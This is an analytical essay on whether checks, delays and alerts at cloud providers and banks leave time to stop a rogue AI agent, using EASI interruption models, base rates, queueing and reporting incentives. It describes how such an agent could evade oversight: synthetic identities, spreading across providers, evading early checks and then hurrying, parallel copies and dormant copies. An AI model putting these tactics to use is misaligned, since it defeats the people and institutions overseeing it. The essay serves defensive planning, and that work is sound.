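# Whether delays and alerts give institutions enough time to stop a rogue AI agent

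## What has to happen between a warning and a response

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that takes actions its operator has not authorised and may not know about. It needs computers to run on, and computers cost money. Unless it stays on its operator's machines, it has to get accounts, funds and processing power from intermediaries, which are companies run by people, such as cloud providers, banks, payment processors and software hosts. It depends on their services for most of what it can do. Many of these companies already check who their customers are, for reasons unrelated to AI, but the checks let some impostors through. Whether imperfect checks would help against a rogue agent depends largely on whether someone notices and acts in time.

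Suppose an agent tries to rent servers with a payment account it opened a few hours earlier under a synthetic identity. RUSI's *Algorithms of Evasion* (2026), a paper from a British security think tank, defines a synthetic identity as a fabricated one that combines real and fictitious information. (ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering staff, has raised the possibility that an agent might impersonate people to open bank accounts remotely.) The cloud provider's software finds that the account is a poor match for the identity document, so it holds the order and puts a flag in a queue at the provider. The next day the agent sends another document, and the software accepts it. The check has failed to keep the agent from getting servers, but it has delayed the agent by a day and left a record of the attempt that a person could read.

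Government testers already measure abilities close to some of those in this story. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests in which AI models try to pass know-your-customer checks (the identity checks that financial firms run on new clients) and to buy computing power from a cloud provider. On eleven simplified tasks related to self-replication, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The institute cautions that success on simplified tasks does not guarantee success in a real setting. The summer 2025 models are now more than a year old.

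### Why an imperfect check might still help

Several checks can be useful together even if each one often fails. The UK AI Security Institute points out that an AI system would have to complete several actions in sequence, undetected, to replicate in the real world. Suppose it must pass five checks, each of which flags only one attempt in five. Its chance of passing all five without a flag is 0.8^5, or about 33%. An agent that kept trying would need about three attempts on average to get through unflagged once, and the other two would leave flags. This calculation favours the defender because it assumes that the checks fail independently, whereas an agent that has learned to satisfy one provider's check has probably learned something about the next one.

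Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have proposed designing security so that even a superintelligent agent must rely more and more on routes with a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuading a human being. Gruetzemacher (2026) builds on this proposal in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a RAND paper making a similar point, that the likelihood of failure compounds if several people must act together to bypass a control. The post also objects that this kind of security work may take years, which is too long if AI capabilities advance quickly.

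Failed attempts expose the agent and cost it money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI systems that pay their own way, which survive only if expected revenue at least covers operating cost. That cost includes the overhead from failures and retries, so each rejected application makes the condition harder to meet. Even an agent with plenty of money may run on one host or through one account tied to a verified identity, and the paper identifies this as a choke point, since whoever shuts down that host or account can stop the agent. *On the Loose*, a 2026 essay on the website Hyperdimensional, treats the need to find and pay for computing power as the only limit on replication that is intrinsic to AI. People will have to devise most of the others. The essay argues for making it harder for such agents to act in the physical world, for persistent identifiers that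 make them traceable, and against anonymous cloud accounts with access to large-scale computing. *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how platforms could use identifiers to block any agent without a valid ID and so gain an audit trail.

The argument that imperfect checks expose a rogue agent assumes that somebody will read the audit trail. The basic objection is that a check doesn't ensure this, and an unread audit trail stops nothing. If nobody opens the provider's queue, the check only delays the agent by a day, which matters little if its plan can wait that long.

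Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud providers and governments affects how common such agents are but cannot rule them out, because an agent can spread over several providers and jurisdictions and pay in cryptocurrency. An agent that goes to a provider without checks faces no delay and raises no flag, so strict checks at some firms could push the activity to places where nobody is watching. This weakens the case for checks but does not defeat it. Checks still leave the agent fewer providers to use, and if fewer agents get started, the people reading flags have more time for each.

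### Three times that are easy to confuse

Saying that the check "bought a day" conflates three quantities. Imposed delay is the time that a check or obstacle adds to what the agent is trying to do, here the day it spent on a second document. Detection lag is the time between the first observable sign of a problem and the first alert about it. If the payment account already looked odd when the agent opened it, the lag is the few hours between then and the provider's flag. Response time is the time between that alert and an action that stops the activity.

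How long a check delays the agent depends on the obstacle and the agent's skill. The detection lag depends on what the firm records and which rules it runs over those records. Response time depends mostly on staffing, procedure and law. A provider could halve its detection lag by buying better software without changing its response time.

Usable warning time is the time left between an alert and the harm, minus the response time. Write H for the hours the agent would need from the first sign to the harm if nothing got in its way, D for the delay imposed after that sign, L for the detection lag and R for the response time. Then usable warning time is

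W = H + D − L − R.

In an invented example, an agent needs 10 hours to cause harm, the check adds 24, and the alert comes 2 hours after the first sign, which leaves 32 hours between alert and harm. If the provider takes 20 hours to respond, W is 12 hours and the warning is useful. If the alert arrives on a Friday evening and the provider takes 65 hours to close the account, W is minus 33 hours and the warning comes too late, even though the check, the delay and the alert are the same. D also counts only the delay that follows a sign, a point that formal models of interruption make precise. A week that an agent spends stuck where nobody could observe it does not count, because it gives nobody time to respond.

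For an agent that copies itself, the deadline that matters may fall well before the first visible damage. While the agent depends on one account, closing that account stops it. Once copies exist elsewhere, responders have to keep taking them down at least as fast as new ones start, or the agent persists. Qu and colleagues write this condition for persistence as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that containment may be ineffective if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A provider that treats the first visible damage as its deadline may therefore overestimate how much time it has.

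### From sign to execution

Frameworks for AI emergencies often borrow the stages of ordinary computer-incident response. Gruetzemacher lists detection, verification, response and recovery, but treats the first two as outside the framework's scope. For a flag at an intermediary, many of the problems arise in those early stages, so they need to be divided further. A sign has to become an alert, and someone then has to triage the alert, investigate it, decide what to do and carry out the decision.

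A warning sign becomes an alert only if a system records it and a rule flags it. In the server case, the payment processor sees a new account, the cloud provider sees a large order from a new customer, and a software host may see an unusual upload. Each observation is unremarkable alone, and no firm sees them all. The firms also would not know what to look for. Somani and colleagues find no clear consensus on the best warning signs of a loss of control, and they note that current detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by AI developers, neither of which involves a payment processor.

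Triage is the first sorting of alerts into those to dismiss, investigate or escalate. The simplest failure is that no one reads an alert, because there are too many to review in a shift or no one is working that weekend. Someone who has seen hundreds of similar alerts come to nothing may also dismiss the next one in seconds. This decline in response when most alerts prove false or unimportant is called alert fatigue. The action rate is the share of alerts that lead anyone to investigate or intervene. It can be low because staff sort alerts well or because they neglect them.

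An investigation can fail because the investigators don't understand what they have found. Fraud investigators can recognise a stolen card, but a synthetic identity looks much the same whether a person or an AI system is behind it, so they will probably conclude that it is ordinary fraud. Closing the account for that reason would do some incidental good, but it would give nobody a reason to look for the same agent's accounts at other firms. AI specialists are not much better able to say what to look for. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found no common definition of loss of control. They worry that without one, people will raise false alarms over minor events and fail to recognise real early signs.

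Even an investigator who understands the case may lack decision rights, the recognised authority to order an activity stopped. A payment processor can close an account on its own service, but it cannot order a cloud provider in another country to shut down servers, and the cloud provider may hesitate to cut off a paying customer on another firm's suspicion. Those who do have the authority have little guidance on when to use it, since Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The agent's operator should be the easiest party to ask, but it may have nobody ready to answer. In a Deloitte survey cited in a 2026 RAND paper, only one in five companies already implementing AI claimed a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

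Execution requires the means to stop the agent. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, the agents reached another company's networks but kept running on OpenAI's hardware, and *On the Loose* observes that someone could have shut that hardware down as a last resort. Stopping an agent with copies at several providers requires a separate order to each provider. The stop may also be temporary. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system working against its controllers may leave dormant copies and start again once containment relaxes, in which case the response time is longer than everybody believed.

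Delays at these links add up, and if any one link fails completely, the others are useless. Gruetzemacher argues that response should still function when detection and verification work badly, partly because some events may move faster than people can make decisions. For accidental losses of control, the framework proposes automatic circuit-breakers like the trading halts on stock exchanges. A default hold works similarly. It either keeps activity paused until someone clears it or pauses activity unless someone clears it in time. In both cases, responders don't have to act faster than the agent, but innocent customers have to wait for a person to clear them.

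### The closest long-running comparisons

Banks have worked with a version of this chain for decades. They and other regulated firms must send the authorities a suspicious-activity report (SAR) when they suspect crime. Typically, software monitors transactions and raises alerts, and staff clear some and look into others. If the suspicion remains, a compliance officer files a SAR with a national agency, which makes it available to investigators. A SAR provides information but is not an order to act. In the United States, for example, filing one does not by itself freeze the account, and the bank cannot control whether anyone reads it. A cloud provider that flags a strange customer could be in much the same position, holding the warning sign in its own records while another institution has the power to pursue it.

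A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to alerts. Monitoring software collects records of logins, network traffic and running programs, and raises an alert when something matches a rule or departs from the usual pattern. In many SOCs, junior analysts triage the alerts and pass doubtful cases to more experienced colleagues, who bring in incident responders if the attack looks real. A SOC can often disconnect a machine or disable an account without asking an outside authority, so it is the better model for an AI developer or cloud provider that discovers a rogue agent on its own systems.

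SAR and SOC staff search a mass of innocent activity for people who are trying to pass as ordinary customers or users. Many other workplaces, such as hospitals and cockpits, also depend on alarms, but nobody is trying to hide a failing heart from a monitor. SAR and SOC staff have also done this work long enough to leave records of it.

The comparison is weakest on speed. Launderers and human intruders have to sleep, and launderers also have to wait for banks to process payments, whereas an agent can work through nights and weekends at machine speed. *On the Loose* also expects agents to operate in swarms that could spread over dozens of cloud providers, and a team that can handle one intruder may have no procedure for several hundred. Human criminals adapt to controls too, but Qu and colleagues describe an agent that would continuously monitor its own failure rates and account bans, test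 changes of tactics and deploy them. Such an agent would learn from every rejection, which weakens the assumption that five checks are independent. The comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect, because a launderer can lie low for a year at little cost, while an agent that keeps working has to keep paying for computers, and each payment is another chance to notice it. The overall effect of these differences is hard to judge because alerts about rogue agents have only a short record.

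The evidence therefore has to be pieced together from several kinds of source. Timing and queueing models can show which combinations of delay, lag and staffing could work at all, if they use realistic numbers. Experiments on false alarms can isolate how people's behaviour changes as alerts become less reliable, though a laboratory volunteer has less at stake than an analyst. The records of SARs and SOCs cover real institutions over many years, but reports and closed alerts are easier to count than prevented harms. The AI incidents of 2026 are the most direct evidence of how people respond to agents acting at their own speed, but there are few of them, and the companies involved wrote parts of the account themselves. Systems that hold activity by default can show the drawbacks of stopping whenever nobody responds. Laws and emergency plans show who is formally allowed to give an order, and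 exercises are a somewhat better guide to whether that person would give it in time.

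## When delay counts: models of detection and response time

A fence or a locked door rarely stops a determined intruder, so engineers who design security for nuclear sites need to know whether it delays the intruder long enough, after detection, for guards to arrive. In the 1970s Sandia, an American government laboratory, turned this question into a calculation called EASI, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presented the method as simple enough for a hand-held programmable calculator, and Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) gives it a chapter. Gordon and Wyss (2005), also at Sandia, compared two ways of extending this kind of measure to sites where computers run the physical security. The calculation also works for a rogue AI agent, although some of its assumptions fit an agent much less well than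 they fit a human intruder.

### How EASI works

EASI treats an attack as a list of tasks in a fixed order. Each task takes some time, and a sensor at the start of a task has some probability of detecting the intruder. At each sensor, the engineer subtracts the time the guards need to respond from the time the intruder still needs to finish. An alarm is useful only if this difference, the usable warning time, is positive. The critical detection point is the last point on the path where it is positive, and any alarm after that comes too late.

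If all the times are fixed, the probability of interruption is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ),

where p₁ to pₖ are the detection probabilities at the sensors up to and including the critical detection point. The product is the chance that all of those sensors miss the intruder. Sensors further along the path do not enter the formula at all.

The calculation also excludes delay before the first detection, because it gives the guards no extra time after the alarm. Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007), in *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, write that such delay is "of no value" to the system's effectiveness. They acknowledge that it may deter some intruders, but they leave deterrence out because it is hard to measure.

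The manual also explains the flaws in two simpler measures. Comparing the total delay on a path with the guards' response time ignores whether anyone will notice the intruder, and adding up the chances of detection along the whole path doesn't show whether guards can arrive in time. Whitehead and colleagues count an alarm as a detection only after a person has assessed it and judged it valid. At a cloud provider, that assessment is triage, and the time it takes belongs in the response time.

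Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, work through the case of a saboteur who crosses open ground and breaks through two locked doors. A camera over the open ground has a 30% chance of detecting him, and the sensors on the doors have a 97% chance each. Nine alarms in ten reach the guards, who need four minutes to respond. From the first door, the saboteur needs only 3.6 more minutes on average to finish, so the door sensors usually go off too late, and the probability that the guards interrupt him is 0.35. Raising the camera's chance of detection to 80% increases that probability to 0.75. Halving the response time instead increases it to 0.91, because the guards can then respond in time to the sensor on the first door.

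### A rogue agent with four steps

Suppose an agent needs two days to open a payment account under a false identity, one day to move money into it, half a day to rent servers, and a day and a half to get copies of itself running on them. The running copies count as the harm here. A check at the start of each step raises an alert with probability 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, respectively. All these numbers are invented.

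The agent has 5 days of work left at the first check, 3 at the second, 2 at the third and 1.5 at the fourth. If the response takes 2.5 days, only the first two checks leave enough time, and the probability of stopping the agent is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. If the response takes 6 hours, all four checks leave enough time, and the probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.83. If the response takes 6 days, which is longer than the whole attack, the probability is 0 however good the checks are.

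| Response time | Checks that count | Probability of stopping the agent in time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 days | All four | 0.83 |
| 1.5 to just under 2 days | First three | 0.66 |
| 2 to just under 3 days | First two | 0.58 |
| 3 to just under 5 days | First only | 0.30 |
| 5 days or more | None | 0 |

Both simpler measures make the firms with the 2.5-day response look safer than they are. The agent succeeds 42% of the time, even though the total delay is 5 days, twice what the firms need, and the chance of an alert somewhere on the path is 0.83.

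The example also assumes that an alert appears as soon as a check catches something. If each alert takes a day to appear, the agent has 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 days left when the alerts arrive. Only the first check still leaves at least 2.5 days, so the probability drops from 0.58 to 0.30. It would drop by the same amount if the response took a day longer.

### Spending on delay, detection or response

A firm could try to raise the probability above 0.58 by slowing the agent down. Adding a day to the first step doesn't change the probability, because an alert at the first check already left enough time and the later checks are no further from the harm than before. Adding slightly more than a day to the last step means that an alert at any of the four checks leaves enough time, which raises the probability to 0.83, the same as cutting the response to 6 hours. Delay is most useful between a check that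 can raise an alert and the harm, and the firms that control the last steps are the ones that can add it there.

The benefit of better detection also depends on where the check comes in the sequence. Raising detection at the first check from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts the result to 0.70, while a perfect detector at the third or fourth step leaves it at 0.58. But evidence tends to accumulate as an agent proceeds. A provider can tell little from a new account, and much more once that account has received money from an odd source and then ordered a large number of servers. The checks most likely to catch an agent are therefore probably the late ones, which only a fast responder can use.

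Responding faster helps only when it crosses certain thresholds. Cutting response time from 2.5 days to 2.1 makes no difference, but cutting it to just under 2 days makes the third check useful, and cutting it to under 1.5 days makes the fourth useful too. Beyond that, responding in 6 hours is no better than responding in 30, if the other numbers in the example stay the same.

The value of an improvement depends on what a site already has. In *Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia training exercise about an attack on a reactor building, cutting the guards' response time from 146 seconds to 90 raises the probability that they interrupt the attack from 0.54 to 0.88. Two more minutes of delay around the plutonium raise it to 0.99. A new sensor on the inner fence then adds nothing, mainly because the exercise introduces it last. Early sensors can still be worth the money. At the original response time,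 an alarm from that fence would have left the guards 176 seconds, 30 more than they needed.

An alert helps only if someone acts on it. EASI multiplies each detection probability by the chance that the alarm reaches the guards. For an intermediary, that second factor can be the share of alerts that staff act on. If they act on one alert in ten, the probabilities for the first two checks fall from 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.03 and 0.04. With a response time of 2.5 days, the probability of stopping the agent then falls from 0.58 to 1 − 0.97 × 0.96, or about 0.07.

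At that action rate, cutting the response to 6 hours raises the figure only to 0.13. Keeping the slow response but acting on half of the alerts would raise it to 0.32. A firm that ignores most of its alerts therefore has little reason to work on speed first. It may also have little reason to buy more sensitive software. The formula uses only the product of the detection probability and the action rate, so doubling both detection probabilities while halving the action rate leaves the figure unchanged. The action rate could easily fall that much, because people tend to act on a smaller share of alerts as the number of alerts grows.

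### Checks that fail together

Multiplying the chances of a miss is correct only if passing one check does not make an agent more likely to pass the next. At the other extreme, any agent that can pass the strictest check would also pass all the others, so the probability of an alert is that of the strictest check that counts. This assumption lowers the probability from 0.58 to 0.40 with a 2.5-day response, and from 0.83 to 0.50 with a 6-hour response.

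Most sets of checks presumably fall somewhere in between. If three firms buy the same document-checking software, they are close to having one check between them. A firm that examines documents and another that examines patterns of payment are nearer to independence, because a good forgery does little to make the payments look normal. This is a reason to add different kinds of checks rather than more of the same. Overlap between checks also makes the 6-hour figure look more fragile than the 2.5-day one, since it relies on four separate chances instead of two.

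### Times that nobody knows exactly

The fixed times in the example are a simplification that EASI itself does not make. Bennett and Sasser treat the task times and the response time as independent and normally distributed. If the agent has on average T days left at a check, the response takes on average R days, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two, then the chance that the response comes in time is

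r = Φ((T − R) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. EASI takes each check in turn and multiplies the chance that all earlier checks missed the agent, the chance that this one raises an alarm and the chance r that the response then comes in time. The probability of interruption is the sum of these products. With fixed times, r is 1 up to the critical detection point and 0 after it, and the sum reduces to the shorter formula.

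Suppose the response to the four-step agent still averages 2.5 days but has a standard deviation of one day. The probability falls from 0.58 to about 0.54, because some late alerts now get a quick response and some early ones get a slow one. The drop is larger when the margin is small. In the Sandia training exercise, the intruder at the critical detection point has 164 seconds left and the guards need 146, a margin of 18 seconds. The standard deviation of the guards' time is 44 seconds, so EASI gives a probability of 0.54, compared with about 0.78 from the shorter formula.

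A normal curve describes scatter around an average but does not correct for a wrong average. A report on adversary delay by Sandia National Laboratories describes the traditional method as adding up task times "with little regard to uncertainty". It also mentions that intruders lose efficiency over a series of tasks. With human intruders, this may give guards more time than the total suggests, but there is little reason to expect an AI agent to tire in the same way.

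If the four-step agent worked slightly more than twice as fast as expected, it would finish the entire attack in less than 2.5 days, and the probability would fall from 0.58 to 0 with the same checks in place. The probability for the team with the 6-hour response would still be 0.83. For that team, the last check would stop being useful only if the agent worked more than six times as fast as expected, and all the checks would stop being useful only if it worked twenty times as fast. This is the best argument for responding faster than the table seems to require, because a team that takes 30 hours matches the 6-hour team only if its estimate of the agent's speed is right.

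Nuclear engineers can measure how long a barrier lasts. Whitehead and colleagues describe software with a database of delay times from performance tests against intruders with various tools and skills. A provider could test how long its identity checks delay an AI agent, but it would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, because AI agents improve faster than the tools for cutting through a concrete wall.

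Response times are easier to measure, although people still get them wrong. Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process*, insist that inputs be tested, with manufacturers' figures serving only as a starting point. They also say that live exercises are often the only way to discover human weaknesses such as poor training. A provider that takes its response time from its own written procedure has not tested how long it takes to respond.

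### An agent that notices the check

EASI allows for a clever intruder. Whitehead and colleagues explain that it assumes the intruder avoids detection as far as possible up to the critical detection point and then hurries. An agent that knew its provider took 2.5 days to respond could do the same. If careful preparation halved its chance of detection at the first two checks, the probability of stopping it would fall from 0.58 to 0.32. It could be careless at the last two, because detection there would come too late to stop it. In the model, the days it spent preparing would not raise its risk of being stopped, because they come before any detection.

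EASI doesn't account for intruders who change their plans after an alarm, since it keeps their task times the same whether or not a sensor has gone off. But many checks at intermediaries are visible to the customer. When a provider holds an order and asks for a second document, the customer learns at once that something looked wrong. If the agent can then finish in a fifth less time, an alert at the second check leaves 2.4 days instead of 3. That is too little for a 2.5-day response, so the probability of interruption drops to 0.30.

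The provider could flag the account silently and let the order through. The agent would then have no reason to hurry, but the check would no longer delay it. Hurrying saves the agent 0.6 days after the second check, so a visible hold there is better than a silent flag if it lasts a day, but worse if it lasts an hour.

A flagged agent might also abandon the account and start again under another name. Responders who arrive in time would then close an empty account, and this would count as a success under the formula. Nuclear engineers deal with part of this problem by separating interruption, where guards reach the intruder in time, from neutralization, where they defeat the intruder. Byrum and colleagues multiply the two probabilities to get the effectiveness of the whole system. If closing the account stops the agent only half the time, a 0.58 probability of interruption gives an overall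 effectiveness of 0.29.

### Many copies instead of one intruder

EASI examines one path at a time, so a designer runs it on many paths to find the weakest. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2025 guidance, says that the most vulnerable path determines whether a design is adequate. An agent can choose between providers much as an intruder can choose between paths. If a rival firm omits the second check, a well-informed agent goes there, and the probability of stopping it is 0.30 no matter how much the stricter firm improves.

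An attacker may also take several paths at once instead of choosing the weakest one. The IAEA guidance covers diversions and attacks by split teams with a separate method, in which experts write out particular scenarios and test the site against them. Such attacks are expensive at a nuclear plant because each extra intruder has to be recruited, equipped and trained. An agent with money for more computing power may be able to add another copy of itself for the price of the servers.

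Suppose ten copies follow the four-step path at the same time through separate accounts, and the checks catch or miss each copy independently. If responders have to catch each copy separately, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.58 to the tenth power, or about 0.4%. A 6-hour response raises this to only about 16%. Even a system that stopped a single copy 99% of the time would let at least one of the ten through in about one in ten such attempts.

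Running ten copies also makes detection far more likely, with an over 99.9% chance that at least one triggers an alert at the first two checks. If that alert led responders to all ten accounts within the 2.5 days, running copies in parallel would be a serious mistake for the agent. Copies of one agent probably pass and fail the same checks more often than independence implies, which moves both extremes back towards 0.58. Even so, the result depends much less on the checks than on whether the person who handles the first alert can find the other nine accounts, some probably at other companies, and get them closed in time.

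## Why more alerts can produce less response: base rates, queues and incentives

Someone has to open the first alert and believe it before anyone can trace a rogue agent's other nine accounts. More sensitive software can make both steps less likely, because it also raises more alerts about innocent customers.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose one session in 100,000 on a cloud provider's systems belongs to a rogue agent. The provider's detector flags 99% of rogue sessions and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Out of ten million sessions, 100 are rogue, and the detector flags 99 of them along with about 100,000 innocent ones. An analyst who opens an alert therefore has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a rogue agent.

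Most people expect a much better figure from a detector that is right 99% of the time. They overlook the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that are rogue, and statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alert is real:

P(rogue | alert) = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f),

where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. When b is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on f. A detector that never missed an agent would still leave the chance at 1 in 1,000. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 1 in 100. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

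*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' theorem to a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a detector that caught both intrusions would also raise about 100 false alarms a day. A security officer might have time to check them all, but Axelsson expected so many false alarms to make the officer stop caring. He wanted a rate of 1 in 100,000 or lower. At 1 in 100,000, the officer would see about one false alarm a day, and if the detector caught 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would be real.

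The arithmetic is sound, but Axelsson acknowledges that his inputs are guesses. He had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills.

One remedy is to use better detectors. Axelsson compared published tests of signature detectors, which look for known attacks, and anomaly detectors, which flag anything unusual. Some signature detectors came close to his standard, while the anomaly detectors had false alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high. Those tests are more than 25 years old, and detectors have changed a lot since. But a firm looking for rogue agents would probably have to start with anomaly detectors, because there is no agreed list of signs to turn into signatures. In Axelsson's review, signature detectors also did much worse on attacks they had not seen before.

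Pooling related alerts may help more. Suppose three firms each run a detector as good as the cloud provider's, and the detectors make their mistakes independently. The chance that a flagged customer is a rogue agent is 0.1% if one firm flags it, about 9% if two do, and 91% if all three do. An analyst who saw all three alerts would have good reason to act, but analysts who each saw only their own firm's alert would reasonably judge it almost certainly false.

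In practice the firms' false alarms will overlap, because an honest customer with a new company, a foreign passport and a sudden need for servers may look odd to all three. Real checks also miss more agents. At the detection rates in the previous section's four-step example, an agent would set off all of the first three checks only 2.4% of the time. Requiring three alerts before anyone acts would let nearly every agent through, so it is better to use a second or third alert to move a case up the queue.

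*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. But waiting for more evidence uses up the time a warning gives an institution to stop a rogue agent.

### How a small increase in alerts becomes a long delay

An alert can also fail because nobody reaches it in time. The simplest model in queueing theory has one team that takes alerts in order of arrival. The alerts arrive at random, and the time needed for each varies randomly around an average. If the team can handle μ alerts a day and λ arrive, the mean time from an alert's arrival until the team clears it is

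T = 1 / (μ − λ) days.

In a simple queueing model, if a team can review 100 alerts a day and an average of 90 arrive, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is 2.4 hours. If a new detection rule adds 10% more alerts, bringing the average to 99 a day, that time rises to a full day, ten times as long.

A team can clear a backlog only with its spare capacity. Suppose two teams can each triage 100 alerts a day, and a fault stops all triage for two days. The team that receives 90 alerts a day comes back to a backlog of 180 and can reduce it by 10 a day, so it needs 18 days to recover. The team that receives 99 a day comes back to a backlog of 198 and can reduce it by only one a day, so it needs more than six months.

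Clearing times also vary widely around the mean. When the mean is a day, the model implies that 29% of alerts take more than 30 hours to clear. If investigating and stopping the four-step agent takes another 6 hours after triage, the response to any of those alerts would take more than 36 hours in total, which would be too late for an alert from the agent's last check. When the mean is 2.4 hours, almost no alert takes more than 30 hours to clear.

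At 120 alerts a day, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing. The team can handle at most 100 a day, so at least a sixth of the alerts are never handled. If the staff work through them in order, a new alert waits two days by the tenth day and 4.8 days by the 24th. Adding the 6 hours of further work makes the response take longer than the agent's remaining task. The probability of stopping the agent falls from 0.83 to 0 in under a month, although the staff work at full capacity throughout.

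Ranking alerts by importance can prevent this. If 12 of the 120 daily alerts go to the front of the queue and analysts drop other work for them, the team clears those 12 in about 16 minutes on average, but all of the delay falls on the other 108.

This works only if the ranking puts the right alerts first. A fraud team may rank cases by the money at risk, and an agent that spends a modest sum renting a few servers would rank near the bottom. If the team picked alerts at random, the agent's alert would have a five in six chance of being opened. Under a strict ranking, an alert in the lowest sixth would have no chance. The firm would have trouble noticing the mistake, because the evidence would be in the alerts that nobody opened.

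A team that can review 100 of its 120 daily alerts could choose 95 by rank and the other five at random from the remaining 25. Each of those 25 would then have a 20% chance of being reviewed, and the team would gradually learn what its ranking misses. In exchange, it would skip up to five alerts that ranked slightly higher.

Pooling related alerts also shortens queues. If a third of the 120 alerts concern cases that are already open, and staff can attach them to those cases in almost no time, only 80 new cases arrive each day and the mean time drops to 1.2 hours. But it is hard to tell which alerts belong together, since ten accounts in ten names may have no obvious connection.

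The model leaves out several things that affect the response. Alerts about many copies of one agent would probably arrive in a burst, making waits longer than the formula predicts, although managers can shorten them by bringing in extra staff. People also speed up under pressure. A team with capacity for 100 careful reviews may get through 120 hasty ones, and the queue will then look manageable even though the investigations are getting worse.

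### Why a firm may report too much

A firm that notices something odd often cannot deal with it alone and has to report it to an authority. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts studies how the threat of punishment affects such reports. He models a bank that monitors transactions for money laundering and a government that decides which ones to investigate.

The model rests on five assumptions. A short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, and in the model it is just a yes or a no. The government fines the bank for laundering it failed to report but never for reporting an innocent customer. The bank is never certain whether a transaction is criminal. The bank has two jobs, monitoring and reporting, and both cost money. Nobody can check afterwards how suspicious a transaction looked to the bank at the time.

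Suppose monitoring suggests that a transaction is innocent. The bank will still report it if

q × I × F > c,

where q is the remaining chance that it is laundering, I the chance that the government would uncover the laundering without a report, F the fine and c the cost of reporting. With invented numbers, let q be 1 in 1,000, I be 10% and c be $50. The bank reports the transaction if the fine is more than $500,000. With a fine of $1 million, silence costs it $100 on average, so it pays $50 to be safe.

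If the bank reports every transaction, the government learns nothing about which ones to investigate. In the model, prosecutions then fall to the level they would have with no reports at all. Society is worse off than if the bank had done nothing, because the bank has paid to monitor and file for no benefit. The fine therefore has to be high enough to make the bank monitor, but low enough that the bank doesn't report transactions that look innocent.

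Takáts concludes that governments should lower excessive fines, and he suggests a "safe harbor", a period in which banks with a good record of reporting face no fines. He also argues that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. A government that takes a crime more seriously investigates more, so an unreported case is more likely to come to light, and banks have more reason to report even if the fine stays the same. If a government alarmed by rogue agents both investigated more and raised the fines for missing one, cloud providers might report every slightly unusual customer.

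Lowering the fine doesn't always prevent over-reporting. If reporting is very cheap compared with monitoring, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everything. When laundering is rare and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time, a fine can avoid this only if monitoring a transaction costs at most about eight times as much as filing a report. Software that writes reports automatically could therefore make over-reporting worse. Takáts proposes a fee for each report, which makes the bank pay for some of the harm it does by diluting other reports. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole and still discourage weak reports.

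A fee could also deter a small firm from sending an important report. A cap on the number of reports would force firms to choose their best cases, but it would work badly in a week when many cases were real.

The American figures in Takáts's paper fit his model. Fines and reports rose, while money-laundering prosecutions fell after 1999. This is weak evidence, since law enforcement changed in many other ways after the attacks of September 2001, and Takáts describes the evidence as scattered. But in a closer study, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks reported more, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. So pressure on banks doesn't have to make their reports worse, perhaps because an inspector can look at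 how a bank monitors its customers, while the fine in Takáts's model depends only on what the bank missed.

Limiting reports to yes or no also makes the model too pessimistic. Real reports can give reasons, which let a reader separate strong suspicions from weak ones. A weak report may become useful later if another firm reports the same customer. But somebody has to sort the reports, and a flood of them lengthens the queue.

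### When the warning is clear and nobody acts

Arms-control negotiators faced a related problem during the Cold War. Much of their debate concerned how to catch a country that broke an agreement. In "After Detection—What?", a 1961 article in Foreign Affairs, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that "detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in the Foreign Service Journal, 2009), because a violator may still gain if the consequences are mild. Four decades later, *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) still called what to do after detection the fundamental question about compliance.

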